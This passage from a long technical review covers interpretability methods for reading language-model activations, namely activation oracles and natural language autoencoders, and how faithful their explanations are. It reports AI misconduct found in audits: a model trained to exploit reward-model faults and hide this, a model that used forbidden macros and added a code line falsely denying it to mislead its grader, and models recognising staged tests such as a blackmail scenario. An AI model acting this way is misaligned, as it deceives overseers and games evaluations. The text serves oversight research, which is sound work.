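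If an explanation is faithful, it should change when the target's reasons change, even if the output stays the same. Suppose the lender replaces its loan model with one that ignores debt:

score = 0.1 + 0.5·A + 0.2·C

Applicant 8 still scores 0.8 and is approved. The table assumes that FastSHAP has learned the correct Shapley values for the model it was trained on, and that the writer has learned from loan officers' comments.

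| Explanation of applicant 8's approval | Original model | Model that ignores debt |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP (income, debt, history) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.2 | 0.5, 0, 0.2 |
| FastSHAP, not retrained | 0.25, 0.25, 0.2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.2 |
| FastSHAP, retrained on the new model | – | 0.5, 0, 0.2 |
| Writer trained on human reasons | "Stable income and low debt" | "Stable income and low debt" |

Kernel SHAP queries the new model, so its values change at once, but FastSHAP's stay the same because its network learned the old model and takes only the applicant's details as input. FastSHAP's correction for the total doesn't help, since the values still add up to 0.7. A lender that uses a trained explainer has to retrain it whenever the target changes. Retraining the writer on more comments of the same kind would not help, because the applicant and the decision are the same as before. A selector that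 marks credit history for every approval also fails the test, because its choice depends on the output.

A language model that describes scores should pass if it follows the table, but the errors about checking accounts show that it sometimes relies on what it learned in training instead. A developer could test this by reversing one sign in the table and seeing whether the prose reverses too. Researchers use a related test on language models that explain their own answers, changing the input instead of the model. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) covers 62 models and reports that larger ones were consistently more faithful on such tests.

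Even a retrained FastSHAP detects only changes that affect the target's output on some input. If the lender stored the original model's eight scores in a table and looked them up instead of calculating them, every query would return the same score. L2X, FastSHAP and Kernel SHAP would then each give the same explanations for the table as for the original model. An explainer needs access to the target's internals, such as a neural network's activations, to distinguish the two.

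## Explainers that answer questions about a language model's activations

An explainer that reads a model's activations could distinguish a model that calculates its outputs from one that looks them up in a table. Activations are numbers that mean little to a person, so researchers use a second language model to describe them in words.

In 2023 OpenAI gave individual neurons written labels. Activation oracles, introduced in December 2025, instead take the activations from one prompt and answer whatever question a person types about them.

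### Automated labels for neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 first reads passages of text marked with the neuron's activity and writes a label, such as "days of the week". Given only the label and some passages, it then predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, where 1 is a perfect match. In effect, the label is a surrogate for the neuron, and the score measures its fidelity.

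Many high-scoring labels are inaccurate. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. On average, only 64% of the words that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only 50% of the words that activated the neuron fitted the label. The neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia.

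The scores miss such errors because each score is based on only ten passages, the five that activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the label would almost certainly get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

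Even a correct label would not show that the model uses the neuron for the labelled concept. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave the model prompts like "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's value with the value it had taken on a different input. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed, but they found little or no effect. The information may be spread over many neurons. A probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, recognised a label's concept almost as well when trained on 16 randomly chosen neurons as when trained on 16 neurons with similar labels (F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.73).

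### From neuron labels to activation oracles

An activation combines the values of many neurons, so it can show what a single neuron cannot. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. To make the training data, they had a language model write prompts that give the target model a goal or persona, such as acting like a pirate, along with questions and answers about it. They then ran the target on the prompts, recorded its activations, and trained the explainer to produce the answers from those activations. Older methods such as Patchscopes insert activations into a model that wasn't trained to interpret them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits LatentQA with fixing this mismatch, but lists generalization to new cases as a limitation.

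Karvonen and colleagues widened the training and called the result an activation oracle. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt gives the layer that the activations came from, then a row of question marks as placeholders, one for each activation, and finally the question. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each activation to the oracle's own internal state at the matching placeholder:

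h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the target's activation, h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. A v of (0, 200) is rescaled to that length, which gives (0, 5), and then added to h, which gives (3, 9). A v of (0, 2) would give the same sum, so the oracle receives the direction of the target's activation but not its length. Replacing h entirely, instead of adding to it, had made the values at these positions grow out of control during training.

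The training data has three parts:

- questions about the target's instructions, taken from LatentQA
- yes/no questions from seven existing classification datasets, for example about whether a film review is positive
- short stretches of text, where the oracle sees the activations for up to 20 tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them

Most of the training examples come from the third part, which needs no written answers, so developers can make as much of it as they like. The full set has about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, took 10 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, it took 90 hours on the newer H200. In a comparison of two mixtures of 400,000 examples each, training on the one that included text prediction gave better results on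 most tests.

### Finding what a model hides

The main tests use the secret-keeping models mentioned earlier. In one task, called Taboo, the target hints at a word but never states it. Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle activations from prompts that did not contain the word and asked what it was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-reading method. In another task, the target follows instructions it receives in coded form without revealing them. The oracle identified 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier activation-reading method. This was the task on which asking the target to complete "The secret is" worked better than the oracle.

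The oracles had been trained only on the original models, so they had never received activations from a model trained to keep a secret. They also had some success with another unfamiliar kind of input. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of a copy trained to give bad advice, and gave the oracle the difference. A second program used the oracle's description to guess what the training had changed. Its guesses scored about 2 out of 5, the same as with a specialised method that needs tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the guess identified the subject, such as risky investments, but not that the advice was bad.

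These results show that an oracle can extract information that is absent from the prompt, but not that the target had put that information together in the same way. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the method, gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle could make that inference itself and report it as the target's belief. Oracles also leave out anything they are not asked about, and answering one question takes more computation than producing the activation did.

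### Reading the text instead of the model

An activation usually retains much of the text that produced it, so an oracle can answer many questions by text inversion, which means recovering the nearby text and reasoning from it. The oracle can also use its own knowledge, which is nearly the same as the target model's because one is a copy of the other. For example, if a prompt mentions the United States and someone asks the oracle which currency the target's activations represent, it will probably answer "the dollar" whether or not they represent a currency at all.

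Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether earlier explainers had needed the activations. They took six sets of factual questions from previous studies and gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 the prompt text instead of the activations. It answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, the same as an explainer trained on LatentQA. With Ministral, another 8-billion-parameter model, the ordinary copy answered 68% correctly from the text alone, and the explainer answered 61%.

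The researchers then trained a separate model to rebuild the prompt from the activations and asked an ordinary Llama 3.1 to answer from the rebuilt text. The average score was again 64%. Rebuilding the prompt could therefore be enough to account for the explainer's overall score, although this doesn't prove that the explainer worked that way.

Li and colleagues separated the target's knowledge from the explainer's by training target models on biographies of fictional people. The prompt gave only a name, and the explainer had to state a fact such as the person's country or favourite food. The LatentQA explainer named the right country 72% of the time when the facts matched what the name suggested, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts between people. With invented names and invented facts, its accuracy was zero on all six kinds of fact, although the target had learned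 them.

The reverse test gives equal reason to doubt these explainers. Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the explainer but not to the target, so the target's activations could not contain them. The LatentQA explainer still gave answers matching the invented facts 12% to 45% of the time. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but a faithful explainer would have reported that the information was not in the activations.

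Activation oracles do somewhat better on this kind of test. When Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the version with shuffled facts, the oracles got about 14% right with open models and 35% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. An untrained copy of the open models got about 5%. The oracles therefore recover some knowledge that exists only in the target model, but most of their answers are still wrong.

### Tests where the nearby text doesn't help

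Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested the public oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on tasks outside the oracles' training. When they asked the oracles about the target model's reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems, 49.4% of the 77 answers were too vague or generic to be useful. More specific answers were often made up. For instance, while the target model was solving a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, an oracle might describe a different problem.

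In one of their tests, the target model received either a complete problem, such as one that gave a swimming pool's length and width, or one with a necessary measurement missing. The researchers found phrases that the target wrote in both cases, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle only the activations for those words. The activations differed because the earlier text did, but the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs and never identified the missing information.

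The oracles also did badly at predicting the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target wrote it. They repeatedly gave "10" and "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. In a third test, the oracle could not reliably distinguish ordinary written reasoning from reasoning in which the target had changed its answer to please the user without mentioning this.

The oracles did better when Jakkli and colleagues asked them why the target was about to change course in the middle of a solution. To find out where the correct answers came from, the researchers edited the target's earlier reasoning so that it changed course at the same words but for a different reason. In one case, they replaced an algebraic check of 17 × 23 with a check of the last digit. The oracle's explanation changed accordingly, but "units digit" appeared in the text just before the activations. Whenever the oracle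 updated its answer correctly, it had repeated a nearby keyword such as this one.

Some of its successes have no such explanation. When the researchers pushed the target's activations slightly towards the idea of a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it showed in the target's writing. This fits the results on secret words, where the text also lacks the answer. Oracles seem better at detecting a concept that affects many activations than at following a particular step of reasoning.

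### An oracle that cannot report a word

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that oracles trained on secret-keeping models were worse at reading such models than a general oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on the activations of those copies. When the target model gave hints, a general oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a model that hid a different word and 35% for one trained on a model that hid the same word.

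The failure depends on which model the oracle was trained on, not which model it is reading. When a target model had both "leaf" and "moon" as hidden words, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon". The "moon" oracle did the reverse. The "leaf" oracle probably learned to ignore "leaf" because every activation in its training carried a trace of that word, whatever the question, and ignoring the trace helped it answer correctly.

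The information still reaches the oracle. A probe could identify the hidden word from the oracle's own activations far more often than chance, even though the oracle did not output it. This result alone is not conclusive, because the probe might have recognised which target model the activations came from. Bersia and Gaintseva found better evidence by removing the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23 of the oracle. The probability of the hidden word then rose again, so the oracle had the word available but had learned not to output it.

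The experiment used one small model and five words, and the differences were smaller for targets that refused to give hints. If the effect is general, developers should train the oracle on a model from before the suspect training, as Karvonen and colleagues did. An outside auditor may have only the finished model, and an oracle trained on it could miss anything present in all of that model's activations.

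### Better questions and better tests

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the vagueness to LatentQA's questions. Many are about details of a long prompt that the activations may not contain, so training on them teaches the oracle to guess. The paper replaces them with questions about what the target model will write next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the target's written reasoning, splits it in two, and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that text.

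The researchers also built AObench, a set of 11 tests, including one on comparing identical tokens in different contexts. Its overall score is adjusted so that guessing gets zero. The new questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. It reached 0.435 when the researchers also supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, trained on text the target model had written, and doubled the injection strength.

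Answers became more specific and contained fewer made-up details, but Bauer and colleagues say that the oracles still confabulate often and that the gain in capability is marginal. Oracles trained for narrow tasks could match a probe but never clearly beat it. An oracle's advantage is that the user can ask a new question without training a new probe.

Some of the poor results may reflect how researchers read the oracle's answers. On a test for reasoning that flatters the user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it nearly always answered "No". But when a flattering case was paired with an ordinary one, it gave "Yes" a higher probability for the flattering case in 83% of pairs. Jakkli and colleagues had found only 60% on this measure with a larger Qwen3 model, though they had just 20 cases. The oracle also did better with more activations. When asked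 why the target was about to change course, its average score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 if it received the last 50 activations instead of one.

### Confidence in an oracle's answers

An oracle is not trained to express doubt, so its wrong answers look the same as its right ones. One way to filter them is to ask the same question several times and keep the result only if most of the answers match. On Taboo, Bauer and colleagues kept the cases where at least eight of ten answers matched. The oracle was right in 94.3% of these cases, up from 46.6% without the filter, but only 19.4% of cases met the threshold.

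*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five sources of confidence on 6,000 Taboo questions for each of four oracles. The table covers three of them. Each confidence column gives the chance that a correct answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Target model | Right, free answer | Right, choosing from 20 words | Confidence: number the oracle writes | Confidence: agreement over 20 answers | Confidence: probability among 20 words |
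|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The confidence an oracle writes down is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong than when it was right. Scoring a list of possible words measures confidence much better and also makes the answers more accurate. When answering freely, the oracles often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password", which takes probability away from the correct answer.

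An auditor looking for an unknown problem has no such list and must rely on agreement. Agreement is good for deciding which answers to check first, but it is less reliable as a probability. With standard settings, it differed from actual accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 13 to 18 points for the other models. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the sampling and reduce this error.

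An oracle can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. The oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva trained on the secret-keeping models often assigned most of their probability to a wrong word, so a confidence filter could miss their errors. Anyone checking for such consistent errors would need a second oracle with different training.

### Rebuilding the text before answering

When an oracle gives a wrong answer, the user can't tell whether it misread the activation or reasoned badly from what it read. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps. One model turns the activation into text without seeing any question. A second model answers the question from that text alone, so a person can inspect the information about the activation that the second model received.

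The text-writing model is first trained to reproduce the original passage. It then generates several reconstructions, and further training makes the better ones more likely. Each reconstruction is scored on how well it conveys the gist, allows questions about details to be answered, and preserves names and numbers. For activations from Llama 3.1, the best version scored 0.624 on questions about the original text, compared with 0.492 for the best competing method and 0.423 for an activation oracle. The same language model provided the training scores and judged the answers, which may favour the new method.

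On summaries of patient notes, which were unlike the training texts and were scored by a different judge, the method invented a patient's name in 10% of cases. Three explainers that answer directly, including an activation oracle, did so in 87% to 99%. The method mostly avoided inventing names by leaving them out, and it gave the correct name in only 3% of cases, compared with 1% to 9% for the others. The preference training also made the text repetitive. In the best version, more than a third of the reconstructions were mostly repeated phrases.

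The stated purpose of this approach is text inversion, which is otherwise a hidden confound. It can show which parts of a prompt an activation retains, and a reader who has the prompt can check the result. But it cannot help with questions whose answers were never in the text. In the Taboo task, for example, even a perfect reconstruction of the target's prompt would not contain the secret word.

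## Explanations scored by rebuilding the activation from the text

Researchers train activation oracles on questions whose answers they already know, so the training covers only what they can learn without reading the activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can be trained without known answers. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns that text back into an activation. The text scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, with results for three Claude models.

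An oracle can guess an answer from the question, but a verbalizer receives only the activation and the same fixed prompt every time.

Anthropic increasingly needs such tools because its newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which may make it harder to catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning.

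### How the two models learn

The verbalizer is a full copy of the target model. Its prompt contains an instruction to describe an activation, and the activation takes the place of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It takes the snippets as input, and a final learned step turns its last activation into an estimate of the original. The target model does not change.

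For an activation h and a rebuilt activation ĥ, both models learn to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The program first scales every activation to length 1. Researchers then report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which works like the R² of a surrogate:

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.75.

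Plain copies of the target don't work as a starting point. The verbalizer writes nonsense because a language model has never received one of its own later activations in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages that broke off partway and asked it to summarize the features a language model would be using to predict the next words. These summaries are guesses, because Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the passages, not the activations. The researchers trained the verbalizer to write the summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the summaries. After this warm start, the FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4.

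In the second stage, which uses no summaries, the verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. Reinforcement learning, with the reconstruction error as a negative reward, then makes the verbalizer more likely to write the texts with the smallest errors. The reconstructor learns from the same texts by ordinary regression. By the end, the FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8.

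This reward doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Training therefore also penalises the verbalizer for moving away from the way it wrote after the warm start. In simplified form, the full reward is

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² − β · KL(p, p₀)

where p is the verbalizer's current set of next-word probabilities, p₀ is the set it had after the warm start, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

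The method takes a lot of compute. For Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The Claude verbalizers generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a closely related design called cycle-consistent activation oracles. Chalnev's verbalizer also had a warm start, but it learned from LatentQA-style questions and nearby text instead of summaries.

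### Changing a rhyme by editing the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check what the texts suggested. In one experiment, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

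The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text. They rebuilt one activation from the original text and one from the edited text, and called the difference between them Δ. Finally, they added this difference to the model's real activation at the line break:

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

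A difference vector made from a text full of mice might work only by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text, and the resulting vector produced more odd numbers than a random vector did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked by making a word more likely. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

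The strongest case involves a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, it replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. But the verbalizer's texts referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the texts mentioned that language long before the reply began and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

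This pattern led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is good evidence because the examples exist whether or not the verbalizer's texts are accurate.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers test models in staged situations, and a model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use. In one Anthropic test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being tested. But the verbalizer's text for one of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

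To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model check the verbalizer's texts for signs that the target recognised a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one text showed such signs. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and less than 1% on ordinary conversations with users.

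A transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 texts mentions a test, so rare errors add up. If each text had a one in a thousand chance of mentioning a test by mistake, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts would wrongly count as aware. The low rate on ordinary conversations suggests that such mistakes are rarer than that in everyday chat, but exam-style questions could trigger them more often.

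The researchers therefore rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one. They also strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argue that it need not be a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes in the same way.

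The method can also miss awareness that the model puts into words. On the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model wrote about its suspicion, partly because the method sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But the verbalizer's texts did not mention the suspicion even next to the words in which the model voiced it. An auditor therefore cannot take a lack of such mentions as a sign that the model was unaware.

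### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Researchers compare auditing methods on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had earlier trained to have a hidden goal. Much of a chatbot's training relies on a reward model, which scores its answers. This version of Haiku was trained on text about a fictional study that listed 52 faults in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. It then learned to exploit most of these faults and to hide that it was doing so.

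The auditor, an AI agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6), could question the model and use various tools. It succeeded if it discovered the motive behind the model's odd behaviour. With an NLA and no access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations.

In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and found that the verbalizer's texts described the chocolate as a known fault of reward models. The NLA helped the agent explain the odd behaviours but did not help it find more of them. The choice of layer also mattered, since the texts from an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

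The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the fictional study. Some of the mentions may have come from those weights instead of the activations. An auditor looking for the motive can use the clue either way, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that the texts describe the activations.

Anthropic also used NLAs before releasing Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for one of Mythos Preview's training tasks prohibited macros (small automated scripts), but the model used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. According to the verbalizer's texts, the line was meant to mislead whatever was grading the task.

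### Invented details

The texts about the rabbit also mentioned someone "wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were related to the passage. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

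Anthropic's researchers therefore read the texts for themes and trust a detail more if it recurs. They check claims about the input against the input, and use other methods to test what the texts suggest about the model's reasoning. Their figures on confabulation cover only claims about the input, because nobody has a reliable record of the model's reasoning to compare the texts with.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They had a language model split each explanation into claims and compare them with the original passage. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or false. When a passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one verbalizer gave it first as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. The percentages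 may somewhat overstate the problem, because a correct claim about what the model would write next could count as unsupported.

The same texts were still informative. A language model given only the verbalizer's text and ten possible continuations of the passage picked the real continuation 97% to 99% of the time. In the singer example, the text has the wrong names but correctly conveys that the passage contrasts a stage name with a real name.

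More training may not reduce confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat during the second stage of training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults rose along with the FVE.

### Four false sentences and a perfect score

An NLA's text can be good enough to rebuild the activation without describing it correctly, though anyone who reads the text as a description assumes otherwise. For example, suppose a target model has only four possible activations, each of which makes it answer in a different language, and the verbalizer has learned to name the wrong language for each one.

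| What the activation makes the target do | Activation | Verbalizer's text | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in French | (1, 0) | "About to answer in German" | (1, 0) |
| Answer in German | (0, 1) | "About to answer in Spanish" | (0, 1) |
| Answer in Spanish | (−1, 0) | "About to answer in Italian" | (−1, 0) |
| Answer in Italian | (0, −1) | "About to answer in French" | (0, −1) |

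All four texts are false, but each belongs to only one activation, so the reconstructor can learn which activation to return. The loss is 0 and the FVE is 1. Any of the 24 ways to match the texts to the activations can reach an FVE of 1, though only one makes all four texts true and nine make all four false.

A true text can also score badly. Suppose the verbalizer writes "about to answer in a Romance language" for French, Spanish and Italian, and identifies German correctly. The reconstructor's best output for those three is the average of their activations, (0, −⅓), and the FVE falls to ⅓. The verbalizer would get a higher reward for the four specific but false texts.

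Lek and colleagues use four directions like these to show that a true and informative text can have an FVE of 0. If the verbalizer writes "French or Spanish" for two of the activations and "German or Italian" for the other two, each text is true and rules out half the possibilities. But the activations in each pair point in opposite directions and average to (0, 0), so the FVE is the same as for a text with no information.

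Their remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text, and rewards texts that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between the activations for French and German, the text "French or Spanish" is enough to identify the original as French. On three open models, the share of unsupported or false claims fell from 78–84% to 61–73%, and the texts remained about as informative. Flow-NLA doesn't solve the problem of the four false sentences, because a false text would still help remove the noise if it always identified the right activation.

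A real verbalizer's warm start teaches it to write summaries that are mostly about the right subject, so it doesn't begin with a random matching of texts to activations. The penalty keeps it close to those summaries. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, tested how much the warm start matters by using deliberately bad guesses from Claude for it. The resulting NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as one with a normal warm start, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. With the normal warm start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% at the beginning of the second stage to 7.6% at the end.

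These results, from a model with 7 billion parameters, suggest that any truth in the texts comes mainly from the warm start. After a bad start, the reconstruction score raised the share of plausible statements only from 0.08% to 0.7%.

### Which claims affect the score

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims made by the NLA that Anthropic released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Activations rebuilt from the full texts scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, leaving the rest of the text alone. The rebuilt activation became noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. That figure was 4.2% under the loosest definition of "noticeably" and 1.6% under the strictest.

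The 2% is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control experiment, a related test looked for a topic known to be in the activation and detected it only 28% of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5%.

Dingeto also changed whole texts. Paraphrasing them preserved 89% of the score, but replacing the content words with filler left only 4%. The score therefore depends on the gist, which many words convey together, so changing one name makes little difference. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as accurately as the gist. Many of the invented details are probably guesses at facts that the activation does not contain, and the reward does little to discourage them.

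### Private codes

Dingeto found a different problem in small models trained on artificial stories. Each story gives a character's name, a place and an object, then an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation after the object and before the activity, so it could not contain the last two facts. The verbalizer still confidently stated all five facts.

One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The verbalizer wrote that Mia was at a market with a mirror and went on to paint. The activation rebuilt from this text scored 0.94 out of 1. Changing any of the false details ("market", "mirror" or "paint") lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, while changing the true detail, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01.

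Dingeto calls this a private code. The false words carry information about the activation that only the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer can use, as in the table of languages. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with a separately trained one to expose the codes. With the original reconstructor, 53% to 89% of the coded claims affected the score. With the new one, only 8% to 23% did. True claims that had affected the score before the switch still affected it afterward. Anyone who trains a second reconstructor could run the same check on a larger NLA.

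Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. Dingeto's paraphrases of the Qwen texts gave a similar result. These results are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but the tests would not detect one that depends on meaning. In the table of languages, for example, "about to answer in German" could be translated into any language, and a reconstructor that recovered the meaning from the translation would still return the activation for French.

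The reconstruction score is also poor at detecting deliberate falsehoods. Dingeto tested a model with 160 million parameters, replacing true words in the verbalizer's texts with the false ones that kept the score highest. These replacements lowered the score by about 87% less than random ones did.

Dingeto addresses this by training the target model so that a probe can easily read certain facts from its activations. With this training, the codes disappeared from the story models. In the 160-million-parameter model, the share of the verbalizer's stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%. But this approach requires changing the target model and covers only facts the developer chose in advance.

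### Secrets that are not in the prompt

Other researchers have found good evidence that verbalizers draw on more than the nearby text. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models to copies of those models trained for the Taboo task, with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as the secret word. The verbalizers had not been trained on these copies.

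The researchers gave the three copies of each model the same prompts, none of which contained the secret words. On these prompts, the verbalizer's text named the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time, and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because the prompts were identical, and neither can the verbalizers' own knowledge, because the verbalizers came from the original models. In this respect the evidence is stronger than that from the audit of the misaligned Haiku.

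In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took copies of a model that each kept a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from each copy's, and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the copies. The researchers also found that an NLA can usually be reused on a lightly retrained copy of its model. Reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model they tested.

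Torrielli and colleagues also reduced the computation needed to use an NLA by training a simple program to choose which tokens to explain. It chooses them by their place in the conversation, such as whether they belong to the user's message or the model's reply. On three of four datasets, explaining only 5% of the tokens kept about 96% of the success rate of explaining them all. An auditor could therefore find most of the relevant texts without explaining every token.

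### Identifying a state without explaining it

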